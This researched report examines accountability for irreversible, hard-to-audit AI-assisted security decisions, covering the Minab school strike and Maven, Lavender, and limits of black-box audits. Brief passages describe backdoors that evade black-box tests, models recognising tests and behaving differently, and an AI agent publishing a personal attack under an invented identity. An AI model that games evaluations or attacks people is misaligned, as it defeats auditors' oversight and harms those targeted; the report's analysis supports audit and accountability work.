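# Accountability for irreversible security decisions made with AI systems that cannot be audited

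## What is an accountability gap, and what makes a decision irreversible and unauditable?

Armed forces, police, border agencies and the people who defend computer networks use artificial intelligence (AI) to help them choose targets, flag people and act against machines. Many of these choices are security decisions, which are decisions to prevent a threat by using force, detaining or searching someone, refusing entry, putting a name on a watchlist, or blocking, isolating or wiping a computer system. People made some of these decisions wrongly long before AI, but the mistakes are now harder to deal with. Some of the harm is permanent, and often nobody outside the agency or its supplier can find out how the decision was made.

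An invented case shows how a decision can be both irreversible and unauditable. A woman goes to an airport to fly to the country where her father is dying. At check-in, the airline's screen shows that the country's border agency has refused her entry. The agency's software, which a private company built, gave her a risk score of 87 out of 100, and an officer looked at the score for about a minute before confirming the refusal. Her father dies two days later. She complains, and after six weeks the agency writes that it has removed the flag. It gives no reason and could not give one, because it stored the score but not the data behind it, and the company has since replaced the model.

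The company in this story is the system's provider and the agency is its deployer. The software is a decision-support system because an officer formally makes the decision. It runs on a closed model, which means outsiders have no access to the model's weights (the numbers set during training), training data or internal workings.

### Accountability as a relation

Much of the writing on AI uses the definition of accountability from Bovens's 2007 paper on the European Union, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. Politicians used the word for almost anything good, so Bovens defined it narrowly, as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences. An accountability gap is a case in which harm has occurred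 and at least one part of this relation is missing.

The actor can be hard to identify. In the traveller's case, the airline points to the agency, the officer to the score, the agency to the company, and the company to whoever supplied the data. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can respond by holding the organisation liable as a whole, holding its head responsible for everyone, holding any member responsible for all, or judging each person on their own contribution. Bovens considers the last of these the most morally adequate. It also needs the most evidence, so a forum that cannot reconstruct a decision will tend to hold the organisation liable instead.

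*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case of an accountability gap. An AI agent running on the open-source system OpenClaw published a personal attack on a maintainer of a software library after the maintainer rejected its code. The agent used an invented human identity, and for over a week nobody could identify the person behind it. Nguyen and colleagues argue that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable, however hard anyone tries, but they accept that changing the arrangement can make it possible again.

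The other parts of the relation can fail even when everyone knows who acted. Suppose the border agency publishes a web page about its scoring system. Bovens counts this as transparency but not accountability, because no particular body has to examine what the agency has published. If an inspector does examine it but the agency replies only when it likes, the agency has no duty to explain. An inspector who receives yearly totals, with no right to ask about one traveller, cannot judge the decision to refuse her. And if the inspector finds the refusal unjustified but no consequences can follow, the agency has only supplied information. Bovens requires that consequences be possible, whether or not they occur. He avoids the word "sanctions" because many ombudsmen have no formal power to punish but still obtain redress for people.

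Even a simple tool can have an accountability gap. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) applied Bovens's conditions to COMPAS, a statistical tool that US courts have used in sentencing to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Anyone with statistical training could assess the method if trade-secret claims did not block access to it. Neither the developer nor the courts have to justify errors before a structured forum, and no one systematically collects reports of errors. Several jurisdictions have restricted or withdrawn such tools, so consequences are at least possible. Rost attributes the gap to institutions, because the tools are simple enough to audit but no one has to audit them.

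### Four gaps in responsibility

Philosophers use the related term "responsibility gap" and dispute whether such gaps are a real problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the term covers four problems with different causes.

A culpability gap exists when something wrong has happened and everyone involved has a fair excuse. Blame normally depends on intention, knowledge or control. For example, a model might wrongly match a traveller to someone with a similar name. The officer could not have known about the mistake, and the engineers could not have foreseen that particular error.

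Moral accountability is the ordinary duty to explain one's reasons to other people. The officer may want to tell the woman why he refused her but be unable to because he does not know. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot explain a machine-learning model's diagnosis to a patient.

Public accountability is Bovens's relation applied to officials. Here Santoni de Sio and Mecacci stress that discretion has shifted. Case officers who dealt with citizens face to face used to hold much of it, but some has passed to the engineers who turn legislation into software and the analysts who manage the data. Many of them work in private firms, and courts and parliaments seldom see their work.

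Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals. A product manager who sets the refusal threshold at 80 and considers false alarms the agency's business has failed to notice an obligation. Other people know their obligations but cannot meet them, such as soldiers who understand the law of war but lack the training to use a new AI weapon lawfully.

These gaps can occur separately, which is the practical reason for distinguishing them. If nobody deserves blame for the refusal, there is a gap in culpability, but there need not be one in public accountability, because the agency can still explain the refusal to a court and compensate the traveller. The reverse also happens, when an officer is plainly careless but no forum can question the agency. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that large bureaucracies produced such gaps without any learning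 software. AI makes decisions more opaque and involves more people in them.

### Why outsiders cannot see how the decision arose

In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in algorithms: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical skill, and the complexity of learned models. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) calls these intentional, illiterate and intrinsic opacity.

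Agencies and companies usually defend secrecy by arguing that people would game a system they understood and that competitors would copy it. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, find both arguments weaker than their users suppose. Gaming is a serious risk only if the system measures its target loosely and people can easily change the traits it measures without changing what it is meant to detect. A traveller, for example, cannot change her age or her criminal record. Gaming also requires that the traveller herself receive the details, and the agency could show them to an inspector instead. Commercial secrecy is easier to justify for off-the-shelf products than for systems a government pays a company to design, because the government has already paid for the innovation in those systems. Cofone and Strandburg's argument is hardest to make for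 security, because a hostile state or an organised group has the resources to evade a system in ways that a loan applicant cannot.

When a system is opaque because people lack the skill to understand it, the opacity depends on the observer as much as on the system. A judge may have the full source code but be unable to read it, while a hired expert can. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) uses the term "shallow opacity" for systems that are opaque only to their users. The company that built the border software might understand it quite well.

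Complexity is different because it remains even when people have expertise and full access. A machine-learning system finds patterns in data and sets its own internal weights. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) explains that people may then be unable to tell which parts of the result come from their own choices and which from the training data. Cofone and Strandburg argue that people often overstate this obstacle, because an agency can disclose a good deal about even the least intelligible model, including the data that went into it and the goal its designers set.

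"Closed" and "complex" therefore mean different things. COMPAS is closed but fairly simple, so a court order for disclosure would make it much easier to audit. A model that anyone can download may be as hard to understand as one that a company keeps private.

The traveller's records are also missing, an obstacle that Burrell's scheme does not cover. Even if a court let experts examine the company's current model, they would be studying the wrong model, without the data that produced the 87. In an audit, someone who did not make a system or decision examines it against a stated standard. A system or decision is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for the auditor to reach a verdict. *Auditable Agents* (2026), which deals with AI systems that act in the world, divides auditability into reconstructing what a system did, comparing it with policy and assigning responsibility. *The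 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) specifies that authorised parties, which need not include the public, must be able to do the reconstructing.

Records have to cover more than the moment of decision. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) describes a chain of evidence from the original requirements through testing, approval and operation to the handling of incidents and policy changes. If tests reveal bad results for some group and nobody records the cause or a correction, the system is hard to audit, even if its performance figures are complete. A court can lift secrecy years later and an agency can hire experts, but evidence that no one kept is usually gone, though *Auditable Agents* reports that investigators can sometimes recover part of what a missing log would have held.

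### Irreversibility as a matter of degree

A decision is irreversible when no later correction can undo its main harm, even if the victim receives compensation. Few decisions are wholly reversible, but some are far more reversible than others.

| Mistaken decision | What a later correction can restore | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|
| Killing a civilian | Nothing for the victim; perhaps money and an acknowledgement for the family | The life |
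| Arresting the wrong person | Liberty and a clean record | The time in custody, sometimes a job |
| Refusing boarding | A new ticket and removal of the flag | The purpose of the journey, if it could not wait |
| Wiping a server | Everything, if a recent backup exists | Whatever no one had copied |

Killing is always irreversible, but whether other decisions can be reversed depends partly on whom they affect. A tourist given the same refusal would have lost a few days of holiday. A wiped server is a nuisance to an organisation with good backups but can be a disaster for one without them. An agency often cannot know which situation it faces when it makes the decision.

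Irreversibility reduces what an appeal can achieve. Let *p* be the chance that a decision is wrong, *H* the harm a wrong decision does, *a* the share of errors that appeals catch, and *r* the share of the harm that a successful appeal undoes. The expected harm that remains is *p* × *H* × (1 − *a* × *r*). If appeals catch 90% of errors and undo 90% of the harm from each, they remove 81% of the expected harm. If *r* is zero, as when the decision kills someone, appeals remove none of it, even if they catch every error. The agency can then reduce the harm only by making fewer errors or less drastic decisions, and both require checks before it acts.

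The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) treats the time before an output takes effect as the "critical window" for human oversight. But Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, observe that AI regulation has relied heavily on reacting after the event, and they favour making developers justify high-risk systems beforehand. Earlier checks can also cause harm through delay. An intruder in a network can do permanent damage while a reviewer deliberates, and a border officer who waits may let a dangerous person through. The case for earlier checks is clearest where a short delay would do little harm and the harm from a mistake would be permanent.

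An inquiry is valuable even when it cannot undo the harm. Bovens notes that officials who expect questions tend to adjust their conduct in advance. A credible inquiry into one killing can therefore lower the chance of another. But the inquiry depends on evidence that the decision may destroy. A killing removes the person with the strongest reason to complain and perhaps the best knowledge of the facts, and wiping a server can erase its logs. Someone therefore has to preserve the evidence before the action and store it where the action cannot destroy it.

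### Three questions that people confuse

When the traveller complains, the agency may answer that its system is highly accurate. Even if that is true, she learns very little about her own case. Suppose a million people travel and 100 of them are dangerous. A system that catches 99 of the 100 and wrongly flags only one harmless traveller in a thousand would do very well in a test. It would also flag about 1,000 harmless people, so roughly nine flags in ten would be mistakes. Test results can show how well a system performs across many cases, but not whether it was wrong about this woman. The same is true of the pattern of errors across groups, which Cofone and Strandburg sensibly propose using to trigger further disclosure.

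Whether the decision to refuse her was right depends on the record of her case: what data the agency held, what the model did with them, what the officer saw and which rules applied. "Right" can mean that the officer had good reasons or that the conclusion was correct. An officer can act reasonably on the available evidence and still be mistaken, or refuse a dangerous person for a bad reason. A court may care mainly about the reasons, while the traveller also cares whether the conclusion was correct.

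Even a complete technical reconstruction would not settle who is accountable for the refusal. *FunnelAudit* (2026), a paper on tracing responsibility in recommendation software, distinguishes causal responsibility from moral and legal blame. Engineers might prove that a faulty entry from a data supplier raised the score from 40 to 87, but that would not establish whether the supplier was careless, whether the company should have caught the entry, or whether the agency owes the woman an explanation and compensation regardless of whether either was at fault.

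## What do known cases of AI-assisted military targeting show?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a US strike destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, was using the Maven Smart System, an AI targeting platform from Palantir. Journalists, researchers and UN investigators have since learned a great deal about the strike, but they have not been able to establish what part the AI played. The Pentagon has not released its own investigators' report.

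### The strike on the school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood next to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The building had once belonged to the base, but the authorities fenced it off and converted it into a school more than a decade ago.

The Associated Press (AP) reconstructed the morning from satellite images, video and interviews (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, The Philadelphia Inquirer). Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, and the school's staff started phoning parents to pick up their children early. One father fetched his ten-year-old son and offered two young relatives a lift, but they said their own father was on the way. He left for the supermarket and heard the explosions ten minutes later. Munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say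 Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, writes that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school, but the AP could not verify the number.

Within days there was good evidence that the United States had fired them. As ProPublica reported, the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking next to the school, and the United States is the only party to the war with known stocks of that missile. President Trump nevertheless told reporters in March that Iran had done it.

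The death tolls differ, partly because Iran kept most foreign journalists out and shut down the internet. That evening, doctors at the local hospital estimated that they had at least 108 bodies and thought the true number was higher. Iranian state media soon gave a figure of 168. The AP treats 168 as the total, but Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites state media for 168 children and 14 adults. American news reports in March ranged from at least 165 dead (Michigan Public, 2026) to at least 175 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Minab prosecutor's final count is 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Airwars, a London group that records civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children,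 and puts the total between 157 and 168. Its figure deserves the most weight because other researchers can check the names.

### How Maven works

The Pentagon created Project Maven to speed up targeting by combining data from many sensors and letting software search them. Google was the first technology partner but left in 2018 after protests over its involvement, and Palantir stepped in. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, describes two main parts. One is a set of computer vision models, which learn from large amounts of drone and satellite imagery to pick out objects such as vehicles. The other is the Maven Smart System, the program in which staff see all the data and plan strikes. Put together from several press accounts, the process runs roughly like this:

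1. The platform brings feeds from drones, radar and satellites, along with written intelligence, into one display.
2. Computer vision models mark possible targets in the imagery. Staff also load sites that are already in the military's databases.
3. A large language model, Anthropic's Claude, scans and summarises relevant documents.
4. The platform suggests targets, ranks them by importance and helps match each one with a weapon.
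5. A commander decides whether to strike.

The Minab site came from the databases and was already labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility when staff entered it into Maven with other candidates, so the mistake did not begin with a vision model misidentifying a school as a barracks. The system's output recommended the site as a target for the first day.

Reports disagree about Claude's role. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that CENTCOM struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, so The Decoder's claim may partly come from confusing targets suggested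 with targets struck. Nobody has published records that would settle the disagreement.

### How the school stayed on the target list

CENTCOM fired on coordinates from a database of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. The entry still listed the school as part of the base. The military's main target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years late, and the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the system's shortcomings in 2020.

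One analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool had no link to the target database, and the note never reached the people who planned the strike. A US official told the AP that the analyst had identified the building as a school. According to The Decoder, other staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

Old satellite images are part of the explanation, but perhaps a smaller part than they seem. The New York Times reported that the images were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. The walls and separate entrances dividing the school from the base appear to have been complete by 2017, and a commercial image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. If both reports are right, even the outdated images should have shown signs of a school, and someone either did not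 look closely or did not recognise them. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

Several later checks could have caught the mistake. US doctrine includes an optional step called "target vetting", in which staff test the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone did this. The Pentagon also keeps a no-strike list of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon office that was updating the list, told the AP that everyone knew it was out of date and that the work stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff. CENTCOM's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams looked at the Minab site before the missiles were launched.

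The most damaging report is that senior commanders bypassed alerts that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date, according to Cohen. Two sources said they did so for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* reports that the alerts were in the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. If that is correct, commanders went ahead despite a software prompt to check the intelligence again.

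### Competing accounts of the AI's role

The first detailed account, published in March, was *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). It cited former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, who blamed the human analysts that build target lists years in advance. They said the base would have been on a list that the US had compiled over decades, whereas the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti added that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since an internet search could have turned up the school. That may be true of some AI systems, but it isn't evidence of what Maven did. Albergotti's sources were also speaking early. The New York Times reported the same month that investigators had been examining whether AI models or other software were to blame.

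In September Bloomberg published a different account, which Torpey summarises. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review described three failures: bad intelligence, outdated imagery and too much reliance on Maven. Some users had expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is not clear why. Staff were also compressing hours of work on target lists into minutes. The White House wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and Bloomberg's sources said the pace left less time to confirm each target.

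A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data's quality. Nobody has seriously accused Palantir of supplying a false record, a charge this defense would answer. The defense is weaker against the charge that Palantir sold a product whose users misunderstood its limits, because a provider can influence what users expect through training, warnings and design. No public evidence shows what Palantir told CENTCOM's staff about stale data.

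Anthropic knows even less about the strike. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg in June that the company has no access to the military's use of its models and does not know exactly how the military used them. He also said that a human makes the final decision and that he thought this principle "was obeyed here". The Next Web points out that he could hardly know this without knowing how the models were used. Even if a human did make the decision, that person may not have had time to examine the target, and people often check a machine's recommendations poorly.

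Most of these accounts can be true together. People entered and kept the wrong data, Maven used that data in a list of recommendations, and commanders approved the list. Whether the school would have been hit without the AI is still disputed. The false entry would have existed anyway, and planners with older tools might well have bombed what they believed was a naval base on the first day. But slower tools might have produced a shorter list, with more time for each target, and staff might have checked more carefully if they had not expected software to catch errors. No published evidence shows which is right, so the AI's causal role is unproven. The finding of overreliance comes from anonymous officials describing an unpublished report, so it should be taken seriously but not treated as established.

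Bloomberg's sources describe users who waited for Maven to raise a problem, while CNN's describe commanders who dismissed warnings. These could be different people at different stages. A detailed log of which alerts appeared, on whose screen, and who dismissed them would show whether the software gave no warning about Minab or the staff ignored one.

### The inquiry

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the US had hit the school, according to Bloomberg's sources. Within a week the military had completed the first two stages of its standard battle damage assessment, which showed that the US was responsible. By early July nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts usually go through all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence to work out what happened. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for a strike of such importance.

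A US official told CNN that a separate, independent investigation had replaced the third stage because agencies with a role in the strike should not examine it. This reason has some merit, since the DIA normally carries out the third stage and also oversees the faulty database. But another source said that both reviews could have gone ahead at once, and the investigation did not stay independent. A general from outside CENTCOM, whom the Pentagon has not named, submitted a first version of the report in April. It went to CENTCOM, the command that had carried out the strike, and CENTCOM held on to it. Only a handful of officers could see what the service members involved had said in interviews, even though other commanders were still launching strikes and might have learned from the mistakes made in this one. The US official attributed the delay to the need to look further into failures that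 went back years.

CNN's sources suspected another motive. In 2025, a third-stage DIA assessment of US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted Trump's claim that the strikes had destroyed Iran's nuclear capabilities. The White House was furious when the assessment reached the press, and the agency's director later lost his job. An analyst who remembers this has a reason to avoid writing an unwelcome report on Minab.

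Members of Congress have received few answers. More than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth in March to ask what role Maven and other AI tools had played, but by September the Pentagon had given no public reply, citing the investigation. About two dozen Democratic senators demanded the findings in the summer. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate's Armed Services and Intelligence committees, also said that Congress had not received enough information. On 15 October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, though it had been nearly finished for months. By early December there was no sign that the Pentagon had published it. The interviews also remain secret, as does any record of how staff used Maven on this target.

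The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran resolved more of the legal question than the technical one. In September it concluded that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes* (2026) reports that the mission found the missile had been aimed at the school. The mission concluded that the US had not done everything feasible to verify that the building was a military target, that its failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence", and that it had acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian site.

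The mission could reach this conclusion without knowing how Maven works, because a state's duty to verify a target does not depend on which tools its forces use. For the same reason, the conclusion applies to the United States as a whole and does not identify which officer, analyst or company failed. "Reasonable grounds" is also a lower standard than a criminal court would require. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible.

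The known changes since the strike are mostly technical. Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features had already caught some anomalies. The Pentagon also announced a new initiative on AI agents. CENTCOM has not described any changes to its own procedures. It matters whether commanders can still bypass an alert about old intelligence, because extra alerts do little if commanders ignore them.

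### Maven's earlier use in Syria and Somalia

The US military was using Maven in combat long before Minab, and its role in one earlier deadly attack is clearer. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi, citing journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Project Maven, writes that the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack. A farm labourer named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that he had been travelling home from an olive press with two friends. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm.

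If this account is accurate, the AI affected the outcome, because the observers had not seen the vehicle. The account does not show whether the software classified the men as fighters or only found a vehicle that people then judged to be hostile. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. He could not have raised the AI's role in his complaint, because that role became public only seven years after the attack.

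Shabibi's study for Airwars, published with The Intercept in November 2026, asks whether civilian harm changed when Maven arrived in Somalia. Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes there since 2007. Shabibi compared the two years before December 2017, when Maven reached the Baledogle airbase, with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the results, from which the deaths per strike follow by division:

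| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the increase in strikes and about 19 from the higher rate. The increase in strikes fits one of Maven's purposes, which was to find more targets faster, but a commander can also order more strikes for reasons unrelated to software.

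The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". This removed a rule that required near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. The rules changed about nine months before Maven, so the period before Maven mixes strict and loose rules, while the period after it falls entirely after the change. That difference alone could produce a rise in both strikes and deaths.

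The study therefore does not show that using Maven led to more civilian deaths, and Shabibi does not claim that it does. A better test would compare strikes that used AI with strikes that did not, under the same rules and in the same months, but outsiders cannot do this because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The accuracy figures in Manson's book cannot replace that comparison. Early Maven models correctly detected fewer than 30% of objects in unfamiliar terrain, and at times fewer than 10%, but they may have been more accurate in Somalia because the developers had first trained them on thousands of hours of drone video from there.

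The Somali figures count against supporters' frequent claim that military AI makes strikes more precise. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. The figures show no sign of such a benefit, although looser rules could have hidden one. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) notes that US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, so future studies may have less data.

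### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known earlier controversy was about targeting people instead of buildings. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender in the first weeks of its war in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that the system scored Gaza's residents by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak it had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers said the army approved using these lists after it checked a sample and found about 90% of the identifications correct. After that, some officers spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm the target was a man. Other software alerted the army when a marked man had entered his home, where the army often bombed him with his family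 around him.

The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the requirements of international law and the army's own rules.

Part of this disagreement may be about words, since a program that combines intelligence on a person and attaches a score could be called either a database or an identification system. Whether officers examined each target properly is a question of fact. Records of how long they spent and what they looked at would help answer it, but the army has not released such records. Several officers gave similar accounts, which is meaningful evidence that the practice existed, but their testimony cannot show how common it was or which deaths would not have occurred without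 Lavender.

### Records, access and consequences

| Case | What the military recorded | Who could see it | Known consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minab, 2026 | The database entry, the 2019 note, satellite images, interviews and an investigation report | A few officers and officials; the public has leaks and open-source research | No announced discipline; the US has not accepted responsibility |
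| Barisha, 2019 | At least two reviews of the attack | The military; Maven's role became public in 2026 | None known; the military rejected the survivor's claim |
| Somalia, 2017–2019 | Possibly which strikes used Maven | The military; outsiders have Airwars' casualty counts | None known in connection with the AI |
| Gaza, from 2023 | Possibly scores and approvals | The Israeli army; the public has officers' testimony | None known in connection with Lavender |

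Much of the evidence about Minab exists and an investigator has already examined it, whereas the agency in the invented border case had thrown away the data behind its decision. In Bovens's terms, the main failure is that the body that should be answering questions also holds the evidence. In one attempt to impose consequences, Representative Thomas Massie filed an impeachment resolution against Hegseth in September that mentions the school. Hegseth was still running the Pentagon when Bloomberg reported in October that the findings would stay closed.

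The Pentagon has responded more quickly before. In August 2021 a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul, and within a month the Defense Department accepted responsibility and explained its operation in some detail. In December it announced that it would not punish anyone.

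## Why can outsiders not audit a closed model, and what would let them?

What an outside expert can find out about a model depends heavily on the access the company provides. Suppose a court lets an expert examine the software that refused the traveller in the invented border case. The company might provide only a login that scores made-up travellers, or it might hand over the model itself, the training records and the names of the engineers.

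### Levels of access

In early 2024 outside auditors of the leading AI models mostly had black-box access, as far as the public knew. They could send inputs to a model and see its outputs, and that was all. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, compared this with deeper forms of access. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gave to other possible outputs. White-box access lets an auditor inspect and run the weights and internal computations, and also train the model further. "Outside-the-box" access covers the material around the model, such as code, documents, training data and the company's own test results. For the border software, the differences would look roughly like this:

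| Access | What the expert could do | What would stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Change one detail of a made-up traveller and see how the score moves; measure error rates on test cases | Why the score moves; how the model handles cases nobody thought to test |
| Grey-box | See how close the model came to a different output; search for failures more efficiently | Most of the internal computation |
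| White-box | Use the model's internals to hunt for failures; study what drives a score | What data the agency supplied; why the company built the model this way |
| Documents and staff | Trace a fault to a dataset or a design choice; learn which problems the company already knew about | Whether the documents and the staff describe the model correctly |

White-box access helps most with rare failures. An auditor who has the weights can calculate how a small change to each part of the input would alter the output, and use this to search for inputs that cause a failure. A black-box auditor has to search by trial and error. Casper and colleagues report that black-box methods are unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. A black-box auditor also cannot test the model separately from any filters around it. If the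 border software looks fair only because a filter corrects the model's worst scores, the expert will not know that the software would become unfair if the agency switched the filter off.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least black-box testing. Such testing works on every kind of model, exposes fewer secrets than deeper access, and gives evidence about the actual system, whereas documents may describe only the intended one. It may be enough for some questions. For example, an expert who changes only a traveller's nationality and sees the score jump by 30 points has found something important without examining the model's internals. But the paper's claim that the results are bound to match how the system behaves in practice holds only if the expert's queries reach the same system the agency uses and that system treats them like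 real ones.

### How many tests would be enough?

Black-box testing has a statistical limit even when everyone is honest. If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it passes them all, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

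An auditor who wants to show that a model fails in fewer than 1 in 100,000 cases needs about 300,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n* for *n* tests, and the auditor needs about 474,000 tests to support the same claim. Even at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, an agency that screens 50 million travellers a year would make 500 mistakes.

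A computer can run 300,000 tests in a few days, but someone also has to determine the right answer to each. At one minute per case, that work takes 5,000 hours, or nearly three years full-time for one person. For border decisions, the right answer may not be on record, because the agency seldom learns whether a person it turned away was dangerous.

The bound also applies only to cases like those in the test. Suppose 300 of the 300,000 test cases involve travellers whose names have several spellings in the Latin alphabet. If all 300 pass, the auditor can bound the failure rate for that group only at 1%, a thousand times higher than the bound for the full test. The test gives no bound for situations it leaves out. A targeting system could pass any number of tests on ordinary barracks without anyone testing it on a former military building that is now a school. Documents and interviews can help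 by showing the auditor which cases the developers left out.

### What keeps auditors out

Companies often cite trade secrets as a reason to deny outsiders access. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance, such as testing inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Companies do have some reason to worry about leaks, though. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

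A company can protect its weights without limiting auditors to black-box tests by letting them run any analysis they like on its own servers while preventing them from copying the model. According to Casper and colleagues' comparison, such an auditor could use every white-box technique they list. The company might still want to hide how it trained the model, but that is a reason to restrict some documents or show them only in a secure room, not to refuse access to the model.

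In military and intelligence work, classification bars anyone without a clearance, even if the company has no objection. Elsewhere, access depends on the contract with the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers who share non-public information usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessors publish.

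Even if the provider cooperates fully, an auditor may not learn how a model was used in a particular case. Anthropic's chief executive said the company had no access to the military's use of its models, so an audit of Anthropic alone could not have shown what Central Command did with Claude before the Minab strike. The deployer chooses the data, the instructions, the threshold and the other software used with the model. Auditing a security decision therefore requires access to both the provider and the deployer, and either can block the audit.

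Models also change, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. This would protect future travellers better than past ones, because an auditor examining an old decision needs the version of the model that made it, and the company in the border case has replaced that version.

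Finally, a system may behave differently during a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution mainly while the test was running. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how an AI provider could similarly detect test questions and send them to a better model. Language models can also sometimes recognise a test without the provider's help. More tests of the same kind will not solve this problem, because the 3/*n* calculation assumes that the test cases come from the same process as the real ones, and that assumption fails if the model can tell them apart. White-box access may help, since an auditor can look for internal signs that the model has recognised the test.

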